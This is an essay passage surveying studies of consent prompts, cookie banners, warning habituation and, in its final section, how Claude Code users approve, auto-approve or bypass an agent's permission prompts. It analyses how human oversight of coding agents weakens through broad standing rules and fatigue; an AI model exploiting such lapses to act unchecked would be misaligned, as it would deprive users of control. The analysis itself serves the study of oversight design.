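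Accepting an app's permission list also authorised whatever the app later did with those permissions. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones to use as their own for a week and logged 27 million requests by apps for protected resources, or more than 100,000 per person per day. Three-quarters of the requests came when nothing on the phone indicated that the app was running, and 60% came when the screen was off.

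The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app asked for something sensitive, such as the person's location or text messages. At the end of the week, the researchers showed people these screenshots, explained what the app had requested and asked whether they would have blocked it. Participants said they would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. For about half of the unwanted requests, they said the app did not need the information for what it was doing. Android had granted all of these requests automatically because the apps already had permission.

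Asking every time would not have been workable, because apps obtained location data, text messages or browsing history 5,111 times per person per day, which would mean a prompt every 17 seconds, day and night. Asking only the first time has a different weakness, which a standing rule for an AI agent shares. If someone lets a bus app see their location to find the nearest stop, the app can check their location again later, when the phone is in their pocket.

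Android 6.0 introduced prompts that appear when an app first needs a resource, and people can refuse one permission and still use the app. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 Americans on their own phones for six weeks and recorded over a thousand decisions. People accepted 84% of the requests. They refused 10% of requests for the calendar and 23% of those for the microphone. In short surveys straight after a decision, many explained their choice by saying that the app did or did not need the permission. A common reason for refusing was that they could change the setting later. The survey questions may have made participants think harder than usual, although the researchers said the study was about app use and did not mention privacy until the end.

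Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, repeated the exercise with 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, covering about 36,000 decisions. People who had not expected a request were more than twice as likely to refuse it as people who had. Participants refused 15.4% of requests when the app gave no explanation and 7.1% when it gave one. Both differences remained after the researchers controlled for other influences, such as country and attitudes to privacy. Participants let an app monitor their permission decisions for a month in return for $10, so they were probably less protective of their privacy than most people.

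It is unclear whether the explanations helped people make better decisions or only persuaded them to agree. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 apps by Liu and colleagues, who found that a significant proportion of such explanations gave the wrong purpose. Some apps show an explanation in their own dialog before Android's prompt appears, and a person who refuses there never sees Android's prompt. A log of Android's prompts alone would miss these refusals, so Cao and colleagues also tried to record the answers in the apps' own dialogs.

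### Rare, concrete and easy to refuse

These records suggest that people are more likely to refuse when a prompt is rare, concerns something concrete and leaves them an easy way to say no. Chrome showed about 43 certificate warnings for every phishing warning, and people were nearly four times as likely to continue past a certificate warning. People hesitated more over a request for the microphone than over one for the calendar. Few people could recall abandoning an app over the permissions listed at installation, but when people could keep the app and refuse a single permission, they turned down about one request in six.

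None of these studies randomly assigned people to different prompts, so other differences may explain part of the pattern. For example, phishing warnings are rarer than certificate warnings and also far more likely to be right. Most people turned back from malware warnings even though it meant giving up the page, so people don't refuse only when it is convenient.

Prompts from a coding agent only partly fit the pattern. They usually show a specific command, but they can appear many times an hour, and refusing one can stop the work.

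### Whether the approved requests deserved approval

Browser makers can check malware warnings against a list of sites known to be dangerous, but no such list exists for most prompts. Specialists disagree about how people should respond to a false certificate warning. Akhawe and Felt describe one view that people should turn back anyway, to give site owners a reason to fix their certificates, and another that people should recognise the mistake and continue. If most of the warnings were false alarms, Chrome's 70.2% approval rate would be a failure on the first view but might be quite reasonable on the second.

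Permissions are harder to judge because the same request may be harmful to one person and welcome to another, so researchers have had to rely on what people say afterwards. The answers depend on how they ask. In the study by Bonné and colleagues, people said immediately after granting permissions that they were comfortable with 90% of those decisions. At the end of the six weeks, they were not at all comfortable with 29% of the cases they were asked about.

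They had not necessarily changed their minds. The final survey asked, for example, how comfortable they would be with a particular app knowing who was calling them, without telling them that the app already had that access. It also covered apps that people had installed before the study began. Some may have granted access to the "phone" without realising that this let the app see who was calling.

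People who approve nearly every request may know what they are approving. In a study by Cao and colleagues, about 29% of the participants who said they were sensitive about privacy still refused few requests. These participants tended to anticipate more accurately which permissions apps would request, which suggests that some of them granted access knowingly. The researchers could see this only because they had also asked participants what they expected.

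## What experiments on terms of service and cookie banners found

Usage records show how people answered a dialog, but it takes an experiment to show how they would have answered a different one. In one study, researchers planted outrageous terms in a contract, and almost everybody missed them. In several others, researchers showed people the same request in randomly chosen layouts, and some changes of layout shifted people's answers by tens of percentage points.

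### A contract with outrageous terms

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a social network the researchers had made up. Its terms of service allowed NameDrop to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Almost all participants (98%) missed these clauses.

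The sign-up page let people join without opening the privacy policy, and 74% did so. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a policy that would take about half an hour to read. Everybody saw the terms of service, which would take 15 to 17 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them, long enough to read about a twentieth of the text.

Nobody would want these terms, but only 7% of participants refused them. Even that figure overstates how many people caught the problem, since only 2% noticed the clauses. Most of those who refused must have had some other reason.

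Participants had reason to trust NameDrop. According to PCWorld, they were undergraduates from a large communication class, and the researchers told them that their university was working with NameDrop and wanted them to evaluate it before its launch. No court would enforce the clause about the child, so missing it did them no harm. By the reading rule, skipping the text may have been sensible. Whether or not the students were careless, their agreement was almost no evidence that they accepted the terms.

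### Dialogs that look like licence agreements

In later work with Oeldorf-Hirsch, Obar argues that companies share the blame for unread terms because of how they design their sign-up pages. *Trained to accept?* (2010), an earlier field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, tested whether the look of a dialog affects consent. They showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in twelve versions, which varied the politeness of the request and the text on the buttons, among other things.

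In this experiment, polite wording made people less likely to agree, although social psychologists had found that people are more likely to agree to a polite request. Button texts that presented the decision as voluntary also made people less likely to agree. The more a version resembled a software licence agreement, the more often people accepted it.

Böhme and Köpsell used response times, and whether people opened the online help, to separate considered answers from automatic ones. They concluded that politeness had a small positive effect, but that a stronger habit outweighed it. People had seen so many licence screens that offered no real choice that they blindly accepted anything that looked like one. This is an example of the generalization described earlier, and it occurred among users of a privacy tool, who presumably care more than most people about what they agree to.

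### Position, highlighting and ticked boxes

Cookies are small files that websites store in a visitor's browser, often to track their online activity. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, consent to tracking must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The law largely leaves the design of the request to websites, and researchers have tested many of the resulting designs.

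Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, ran three experiments on a German shopping website with 82,890 visitors who did not know at first that they were taking part. In the first, which tested the banner's position, 37.1% of visitors clicked on a banner in the bottom left corner, compared with 2.9% for a bar across the top of the page. The researchers think a lower banner gets more clicks because it covers the text people came to read. The higher click rate therefore does not necessarily mean that visitors thought more about the question.

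In the second experiment, the researchers varied the choices on the banner. Where "Accept" was the only option, highlighting it raised acceptance from 39.2% to 50.8% on mobile and from 21.1% to 26.9% on desktop. More visitors accepted when the banner also had a "Decline" button than when it had only an unhighlighted "Accept" button, so adding an option to refuse does not always reduce acceptance.

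Ticking the boxes in advance had a far larger effect. Some banners listed categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, each with its own box. Among visitors who either accepted or refused every category, 0.16% accepted when the boxes started empty and 83.55% when they started ticked. The two groups were similar in size (1,239 and 1,380 people), so a difference in who answered cannot explain the 83-point gap.

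Utz and colleagues compared this result with about three million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to other websites. In those records, 5.6% accepted when the boxes were empty and 98.8% when they were already ticked. The websites chose their own settings, so this comparison is not an experiment, but it suggests that the effect is not limited to one shop. The GDPR does not recognise a box ticked in advance as consent.

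Wording mattered much less. In the third experiment, a link to the privacy policy had no significant effect on whether visitors answered, and it made little difference whether the banner mentioned "cookies" or "your data".

### Removing a button

Many websites put "Accept all" on the first page of a cookie banner and the option to refuse on a second. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular British websites in 2019 and found that half had no button for rejecting everything. Only 12.6% made rejecting as easy as accepting.

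They then tested how the design of consent dialogs affects acceptance. Forty people in the United States installed a browser extension that added consent dialogs to the websites they visited in daily life. Removing "Reject all" from the first page raised acceptance by 22 points in dialogs that blocked the page and by 23 points in banners that did not. Adding a list of purposes to choose from on the first page lowered acceptance by 9 points, and adding a list of the companies that would receive the data lowered it by 20 points. In 93% of cases, participants never went beyond the first page.

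Blocking the page with a banner had no effect on the answers people gave, but it made them more likely to answer. They ignored non-blocking banners 106 times and blocking ones 28 times.

The sample of 40 was small, and most of these participants were young and came from a computer science mailing list. Bielova (2022) reviewed ten banner experiments for the French data protection regulator in *Survey of academic studies measuring the effect of dark patterns* and raised the further problem that Europeans had been answering such banners since 2009, while most Americans had little experience of them.

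In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) ran a larger version of the experiment with 563 American internet users. Their browser extension replaced each website's own banner with one of six designs, chosen at random for each person and website, and passed the person's choice on to the website where it could. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. The table shows the results for that week. The baseline design showed all three options ("Cookie settings", "Accept all" and "Reject all") in the same style.

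| Banner design | Accepted all | Rejected all | Closed without choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject all" moved to the settings page | +5.4 points | −9.4 points | +1.9 points* |
| "Accept all" moved to the settings page | −42.7 points | +8.6 points | +30.2 points |
| "Accept all" listed first | +3.8 points | −0.1 points* | −4.1 points |
| "Reject all" listed first | +0.4 points* | +2.0 points | −2.3 points |
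| "Accept all" listed first, other options in grey | +3.1 points | −1.6 points* | −2.0 points |

*Not statistically significant.

Moving an option to another page had much more effect than changing its colour or its place in the list. On the assigned websites, hiding "Reject all" this way cut the rejection rate by 17.8 percentage points and raised the acceptance rate by 8.3. Some people who could no longer reject with one click closed the banner or chose particular cookies instead of accepting them all. That increase in acceptance is well below the 22 to 23 points that Nouwens and colleagues found.

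Hiding "Accept all" had the largest effect of any design, partly because more people already wanted that option. Real websites don't use this layout, and Farronato and colleagues suggest it may have confused participants.

The extension also varied how often banners appeared, at most once every 10 minutes for half the participants and at most once every 60 minutes for the rest. The frequency did not significantly affect their choices, although people closed more banners without choosing as the week went on.

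In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) used invented news websites to compare designs that favoured agreement with designs that favoured refusal. People agreed to about 94% of requests in the first experiment and 53.2% in the second. Different people took part in each, so the design may not account for all of the 41-point gap. Participants felt more in control of their data when one of the options was obstructed, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a dialog gave someone control.

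### What a yes measures

When researchers assign layouts at random, the people who see each one have the same preferences on average, so any difference in acceptance rates must come from the layouts. That difference is also the minimum share of people whose answer depends on which layout they see.

In the week of ordinary browsing, about 66% of visits ended in acceptance when "Reject all" was hidden and about 18% when "Accept all" was hidden. So in at least 48 of every 100 visits, the person would have accepted under the first layout but not under the second. The number could be higher, since some people may have reacted in the opposite way, which would shrink the gap between the two percentages.

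The experiment shows that acceptance depends on the design as well as on what the person wants, though it cannot show which answer was the person's real one. How much the design matters varies from one design to another. Hiding "Reject all" raised acceptance from 61% to about 66%, so at least one in twelve of the resulting acceptances would not have happened with the button in view. The others might have happened anyway. By contrast, almost none of the acceptances that visitors to the German shop gave with pre-ticked boxes would have happened if the boxes had started empty.

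Similarly, a company that records a 97% approval rate with one approval prompt layout can't tell how much the layout contributed unless it also tries another.

### Perhaps people are indifferent

A defender of these banners could reply that most people hardly care about cookies. Someone with no preference loses nothing by pressing the nearest button, and a layout that changes which button they press doesn't go against their wishes.

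Farronato and colleagues used people's choices to estimate how strongly they felt about accepting or rejecting cookies. They sorted users into 45% who like to accept, 18% who strongly prefer to reject, and 37% who lean mildly towards accepting and are more willing to choose particular cookies. For the first group, the trouble of opening the settings page slightly outweighed the benefit of accepting. Those who prefer to reject found accepting nearly twice as bad as the trouble of opening the page, so they would usually open it and refuse.

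Opening the settings took about four extra seconds, worth four cents at the average American wage of $36 an hour. On that basis, the choice on a single website was worth only about four cents to a typical person in the first group and about eight to someone who preferred to reject. Utz and colleagues also found signs that people who care will make the effort, since rejection rates were similar whether refusing took one click or required visitors to untick five or six boxes first.

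But the estimate treats anything that keeps people from the settings page as part of the effort of going there. If some people did not realise they could refuse on that page, their confusion would look like a weak preference.

Many people did misunderstand their options. In the survey by Farronato and colleagues, 52.2% believed that closing a banner meant rejecting cookies, while most American websites treat it as acceptance. The paper's section on its economic model swaps this share with the share who believed the opposite, so estimates that depend on these beliefs should be treated with some caution. Of the 94 visitors to the German shop who answered a question about declining, 28 expected to lose access to the website. The group was small and self-selected, but people who accept because they fear losing access are not indifferent.

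Regret is a more direct test, because someone who didn't mind should have nothing to regret. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, asked 150 students in Germany and Austria to use an invented flight-search website. Some saw a consent dialog with a highlighted button that accepted every purpose, whatever boxes they had ticked. They agreed to more purposes than the control group and were worse at remembering what they had chosen. After the researchers reminded both groups of their choices, those who had seen this dialog regretted theirs more often and rated the dialog as more deceptive.

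Nouwens and colleagues report that 25 of their 40 participants gave answers that did not match their ideal settings, and that these participants most often blamed the interface. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because 11 of the 25 somewhat agreed that their answers did match, and only 11 disagreed to any degree.

Indifference therefore explains some of the effect of layout, and misunderstanding explains some of the rest, but these experiments don't measure how much each contributes. Indifference is also a weaker defence of consent than of the people who click. Someone who knows the options and doesn't mind which one applies has given real permission, but their acceptance is no evidence that they wanted the tracking. A company that cites a high acceptance rate as proof of its customers' wishes would need to show that they did want it.

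### The EU's proposal to reduce cookie banners

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the cookie rules in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Websites would have to let people refuse with a single click, and after a refusal they could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months. Some uses, such as counting a website's own visitors, would no longer need consent. People could also set their preferences once in the browser, and most websites would eventually have to obey them, though media companies would be exempt. The proposal can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both approve it.

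The experiments suggest that letting people refuse with one click would change some answers, but probably not most. Enforcing a rule that required this would matter as much as its wording. Nouwens and colleagues found that only 11.8% of the websites they examined met three basic legal requirements, even though regulators already objected to banners that didn't make refusing as easy as accepting.

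According to Farronato and colleagues, setting preferences in the browser would help users more than improving the banners. Their participants spent an average of 7.3 seconds on a baseline banner in ordinary browsing. If every website showed one, each person would lose about $4 worth of time a week. The researchers estimate that replacing current American banners with clear ones would be worth $0.60 a week to each user, provided that closing the banner still counted as acceptance. A single choice in the browser would be worth $3.70 a week more than the best possible banner, almost entirely because people would not have to answer again on every website.

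These estimates come from Americans. *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026), a version of the study published through the Marketing Science Institute, adds a survey of Europeans, whose attitudes to privacy and preferences among consent interfaces were similar to the Americans'. In the original study, 62.4% of participants said they would rather set their preferences in the browser than answer a banner on each website.

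## What repeated exposure does to attention

The brain responds much less to a security warning the second time a person sees it. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, measured this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped dramatically at the second showing and kept falling with later ones. People can learn almost nothing from a single showing about how often warnings are right, so the early drop is unlikely to come from a considered decision to stop reading. But people who have already read a warning also have less to take in the second time.

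Anderson and colleagues also tested a "polymorphic" warning, which looks different each time it appears. People's attention to it declined more slowly than their attention to an ordinary warning, both in the scanner and in a second experiment that tracked mouse movements.

### Five days in a scanner

Vance et al. tested whether attention returns after a break by scanning 15 people and tracking their eye movements at the same time of day on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how serious the warnings among them were. Forty of the warnings appeared four times a day. Twenty of these always looked the same, and the other twenty were altered differently each time, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

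The other images showed ordinary software, and 20 of these were new each day, which let the researchers tell habituation from tiredness.

Participants' eyes fixated on an average of 9.1 points in each warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. According to the researchers' statistical model, three repetitions within a day reduced the number of fixations by about 0.76, and a night without warnings restored roughly half of that, about 0.37. Brain activity also recovered overnight at first, but not significantly by the fifth day.

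This recovery suggests habituation, since a night's sleep gives people no new reason to read. The claim that each recovery is weaker than the last has less support. The brain data showed no significant trend of this kind. Vance et al. report a significant one in the eye movements, but their test statistic of 2.64 is below the 3.84 needed to meet the usual threshold.

Within a day, eye fixations on warnings that changed their appearance fell by about 0.20 with each showing, compared with 0.31 for warnings that stayed the same. Fixations on the changing warnings did not recover any better overnight. Animation made some warnings hard to look at while they moved, so the researchers compared rates of decline rather than total fixations.

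Nobody in the scanner had to accept or refuse anything. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues point out in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, an earlier report on the same experiment, that people must pay attention to a warning to respond securely, but attention doesn't guarantee that they will. People might also look at a warning less because they recognise it and have already decided to obey it.

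### Three weeks of permission warnings

Vance et al. measured decisions in a second experiment, in which students reviewed apps from an unfamiliar Android app store for 15 weekdays. The researchers had built the store but told the students they had no connection with it. Each day the students installed three apps on their own phones, and before each installation the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had to pass a quiz on this list before they started.

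The analysis covers the 102 of 134 students who took part on at least seven days. They saw an average of 4.7 warnings per weekday. Of the 7,248 warnings, 2,695 listed a forbidden permission.

| Appearance of the warning | Students | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 55 | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 47 | 87% | 76% |

These percentages are catch rates. With the unchanging warning, each further warning lowered the odds of a refusal by about 2.7%. Over the roughly 70 warnings each student saw, these declines compound to leave about a seventh of the starting odds. With the changing warning, the odds fell by about 1.2% each time.

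The students still knew which permissions to worry about. At the end, they rated their concern at an average of 6 out of 7 for the risky ones and 2 for the safe ones. A break helped here too. The odds of refusing a risky app were about twice as high after a day or more without warnings, although this result was barely significant on a one-sided test.

Students who installed a risky app suffered no harm, so they may have learned that the warnings didn't matter. Vance et al. acknowledge this explanation, which they call the "crying wolf" effect, but it applies equally to the students who saw an unchanging warning and those who saw changing ones. The 21-point gap between the two groups at the end is therefore better evidence of habituation than the 32-point fall among students who saw the unchanging warning. The 11-point fall in the other group could come from habituation to the changing warnings,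 the lack of consequences or boredom with the task.

Refusing also took effort. The store ensured that at least one of the first three apps a student picked each day would ask for something forbidden, so a student who followed the instructions had to go back and choose another. By the reading rule, this would make approval more tempting over the weeks, whatever the warning looked like.

The researchers analysed only the risky warnings, so their results don't show how often students wrongly refused an installation. Students who saw changing warnings may have become better than the others at spotting forbidden permissions, or they may have been more reluctant to install anything.

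More than a third of the warnings in this experiment were risky, so the decline did not depend on harmful requests being rare. The number of warnings was modest for an AI agent, though far higher than in the browser records.

### New text in a familiar dialog

Each warning in the scanner study kept the same wording all week, so a shorter look may have been enough. But the command in an agent's approval prompts changes. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested whether people notice such a change.

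Researchers paid 872 online workers to answer as many copies of a dialog as they could in five minutes. At first, a status line showed only how many dialogs the person had dismissed, and "Yes" was the only button that worked. After two and a half minutes, the "No" button became active, and the status line changed to an instruction to press it to finish the study early. Only 14% of people who saw the plain dialog pressed "No" the first time they could.

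Other participants saw versions with attractors, features meant to draw the eye to the important text. Printing the status line in yellow on black hardly helped, and 15% responded at once. Attractors that temporarily blocked the "Yes" button worked much better. When people had to sweep the mouse across the text to continue, 58% responded at once, and when they had to retype it, 73% did.

The yellow-on-black text had worked much better in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which people saw a dialog only once. A game website appeared to need a software update, and the dialog named the update's publisher as either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft". With the plain dialog, 61% installed the suspicious version and 63% the genuine one, so the misspelt name made almost no difference. With yellow-on-black text, the figures were 39% and 65%. With a moving highlight and a short delay, they were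 31% and 60%. A bright colour can evidently help people notice a danger the first time but do little after dozens of repetitions.

Everyone in the dismissal experiment had seen many dialogs before the text changed, so the experiment could not show how much of the failure was due to repetition. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) repeated it with different amounts of exposure. With no attractor, the share of people who responded to the change fell threefold as exposure increased. The paper found no such fall for two attractors that made people interact with the text, and described them as resilient to habituation.

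Busse, Fahl and colleagues repeated part of the 2014 experiment with the original software (*Replication*, 2019). The table gives the share of people who pressed "No" at the first opportunity, calculated from that paper's counts for both studies.

| Dialogs seen before the change | Plain dialog, 2014 | Plain dialog, replication | Mouse sweep, 2014 | Mouse sweep, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
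| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

Repetition reduced responses to the plain dialog in both studies, but most people missed the change even after only one earlier dialog, so much of the failure must have another cause, such as the instruction to answer as many dialogs as possible. People who had to sweep the mouse across the text did better than the others at every level of exposure. But in the replication their response rate fell by 18 points between one dialog and twenty, so the claim that this attractor resists habituation looks doubtful.

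Response times fell fastest over the first few dialogs. In the replication, people with the plain dialog took a median of 9.3 seconds over the last dialog before the change if it was their first, 3.0 seconds if it was their third and 2.0 seconds if it was their twentieth. With the mouse sweep, the twentieth dialog still took 4.7 seconds. The extra 2.7 seconds per prompt would add about 45 minutes over the 1,000 prompts in the earlier example, and retyping would take even longer.

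These experiments measure whether someone notices new information, which is closer than a brain response to what an agent's user needs. But participants lost nothing by missing the message, and those who noticed it could ignore it. One reported carrying on because "the task was fun". Participants may also have pressed "No" more readily when the attractor annoyed them, which would exaggerate the benefit of the slower designs.

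It is hard to say whether real users would do better or worse than these participants. According to Bravo-Lillo's thesis, *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, people are more likely to take risks in laboratory experiments than in daily life. But the dialogs were the participants' main task, while a programmer often answers an agent's prompt in the middle of other work.

### Paying people to notice

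Busse and colleagues thought the experiment's lack of consequences mattered, so they ran a larger version with 1,236 participants, some of whom could lose money. Each dialog now appeared in front of an inspirational quotation. The researchers told participants to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed by "Unknown".

In two of the three payment groups, each correct acceptance added 2.5 or 10 cents to a bonus of up to 50 cents. Accepting a message from "Unknown" reduced the bonus to zero, while refusing any message cost nothing. The third group had no bonus. The researchers eventually offered everyone the full amount, but participants didn't know this while answering.

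The chance of losing money reduced wrong acceptances by 12 percentage points in the 2.5-cent group and 14 points in the 10-cent group. Busse and colleagues suggest that the larger payment had a greater effect, but the two estimates are too close, given their margins of error, to show this. In a survey afterwards, 87% of those who answered a question about the bonus said it had made them read at least a little more carefully.

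So people who click through dialogs can still pay more attention when they have a reason to, as the reading rule predicts. But the bonus was an unusually clear reason, because it was visible on the screen throughout and people lost it as soon as they made a mistake. The harm from an agent's action, by contrast, can go unnoticed.

Seeing twenty harmless dialogs at the start instead of one raised wrong acceptances by 16 points among people who had the plain dialog and no bonus. This looks like habituation, but it could partly be a prevalence effect, because the design also made bad messages rarer for the people who saw twenty. They had to refuse only 3 of the next 41 dialogs, compared with about half for people who had started with one. The mouse sweep eliminated nearly all of the increase, a better result for that attractor than in the replication.

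Most participants who lost their bonus lost it on the first message from "Unknown". Participants whose first loss was larger answered slightly more carefully afterwards. Both findings suggest that the first harmful request after a run of harmless ones is especially dangerous, because the person has not yet made a mistake to learn from.

### Changing the appearance

Of these remedies, changing a dialog's appearance was tested for the longest time. It doesn't require software to identify dangerous requests. In the three-week field experiment, the warning's appearance changed for safe and risky apps alike, and students who saw the changing warning still refused more of the risky apps than students who saw an unchanging one. This remedy also doesn't require endless new designs. The scanner study used only four alterations, and each student in the field experiment saw four designs for four days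 before the next set replaced them.

Another approach is to change what people have to do. *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs* (Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón, 2007) proposed dialogs that keep changing the form of the answer they require and deliberately delay it. According to Vance et al., people who saw a version with randomly positioned buttons ignored fewer warnings in risky situations than people who saw conventional dialogs. Moving the buttons directly disrupts a practised click, whereas a red background only helps if people look at it and then read the text.

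People can also get used to warnings that change. Refusals still fell from 87% to 76% among students who saw them, and no experiment described here lasted longer than three weeks. Someone who has seen the background turn red before hundreds of harmless commands may start to treat red as routine. That would also make red a poor signal for the few requests the software does recognise as dangerous.

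The experiment on generalization in *The Fog of Warnings* gives some support for making important requests look different from routine ones. Its 600 participants sorted pictures of Batman and had to dismiss a routine notification after each one. When a security warning closely resembled the notification, about 25% of people who saw it at the start accepted it, compared with 46% of people who had already dismissed 14 notifications. Acceptance did not rise significantly for two warnings that looked very different. Those two also asked a different kind of question, about saving or opening a file, so appearance may not fully explain the result.

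A changing appearance could also make it harder to tell a genuine prompt from a fake, because people would have no fixed design to compare it with and less reason to question one that looked different. None of these experiments tested this. The added risk may be small if people rarely check a dialog's design anyway. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite a study by Sharek and colleagues in which most participants clicked "OK" on both real and fake warnings, even though the fakes looked different. The installation dialog that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues used was also a fake, drawn by a web page to look like part of Windows, and most people who saw its plain version agreed to install the software.

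## How people approve agents' actions in ordinary use

The students who reviewed apps for three weeks saw about five warnings a day, but users of coding agents see many more. Anthropic says that developers must make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day because of permission prompts, and that the average user spends 20 hours a week with Claude Code. Evidence about how people handle these prompts comes from usage records, surveys and public reports of damage.

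### Approval rates in Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August, it reported 97%.

The approval rate may have risen because people stopped reading the prompts, or because the agent proposed fewer actions that they disliked. The people answering may also have changed, since anyone who switched to the automated reviewer that Anthropic introduced in March stopped seeing most prompts. The spread of standing rules is an unlikely cause, because it should push the approval rate down. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated either figure, so the method may have changed as well.

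Both figures appear in articles that promote the automated reviewer, which Anthropic sells as part of its paid plans. The company has a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly, and outsiders cannot check its records. But Anthropic doesn't claim that the reviewer always does better than a person. The March article says that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

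### Why people reject plans more often

Claude Code can also ask users to approve its plan for a task in one decision. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual requests, and takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be right, since a plan arrives before the work begins and describes what the agent intends to achieve.

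But rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to improve it. Someone who has asked for a new login page might turn down a safe plan because it uses a library they dislike, or because reading it gave them a better idea. Revising a plan is easy when the agent hasn't started. Few people care which command the agent uses to list the files in a folder.

Users often object to agents' work in other records too. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. If people object that often to finished work, a 39% rejection rate for plans need not reflect unusual caution about security.

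A plan also covers many steps, and a person might reject it because of any one of them. Suppose a person has a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others. The chance that they object to at least one step in a 16-step plan is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. The same scrutiny of each step could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures. The figures do not show whether people notice more danger when they review plans, because they do not include people's reasons for rejecting plans.

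### Rules and settings that remove prompts

Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and that another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program the agent gives it, so a rule that allows every Python command also allows a program that deletes files. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, about half of active users had given the agent almost unrestricted permission; otherwise, about a quarter had.

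A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

The 97% figure covers only the prompts people still see. It excludes users who have switched prompts off and every action a standing rule allowed. Anthropic says many users set up broad rules for convenience, and the automated reviewer ignores the broadest ones.

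### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience, all of whom signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

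More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, stopping it partway through about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, and half lasted less than about 45 seconds.

Anthropic concludes that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Records from the company's own staff are consistent with this. Between August and December, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. When an agent makes fewer mistakes, people gain less from reading every request.

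Fatigue could produce the same figures. One of the practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues sometimes bypassed permissions from the start, and complained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Someone who has switched off the prompts can no longer refuse an action and has to interrupt the agent instead, so interruptions could rise even if people were watching less closely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users do not intervene in more than 90% of turns. That alone doesn't show neglect, since most turns may need no intervention.

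People's reasons for interrupting agents suggest that interruption is a poor substitute for refusing dangerous actions. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically about danger, although some of the corrections may have been.

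Interrupting an agent can rescue a task that has been going wrong for several minutes, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone has read it. In a separate sample of actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Stopping an agent late would therefore often be good enough, but about one action in 125 would need a check before it runs.

The study also doesn't show that individual users changed. To reach 750 sessions between 19 September and the study's publication in February, a person had to average about five a day. The people who did were unusually heavy users, and they may have wanted fewer prompts from the start.

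In logs from outside Anthropic, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5% of turns, near the lower end of Anthropic's range, and that the rate was stable over time. This doesn't rule out an effect of experience, because new users may have joined as others became experienced. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, which is the reverse of what Anthropic had found. If the agent seldom asks, its users have to notice for themselves when it has misunderstood them.

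Objecting to finished work may not make up for lighter checks either. In sessions where the agent wrote almost all of the code that was kept, users objected about as often as in other sessions. Yet an automated scan found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in that code, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code. The scan didn't cover the commands the agent ran, but it shows that users can object often and still miss security problems.

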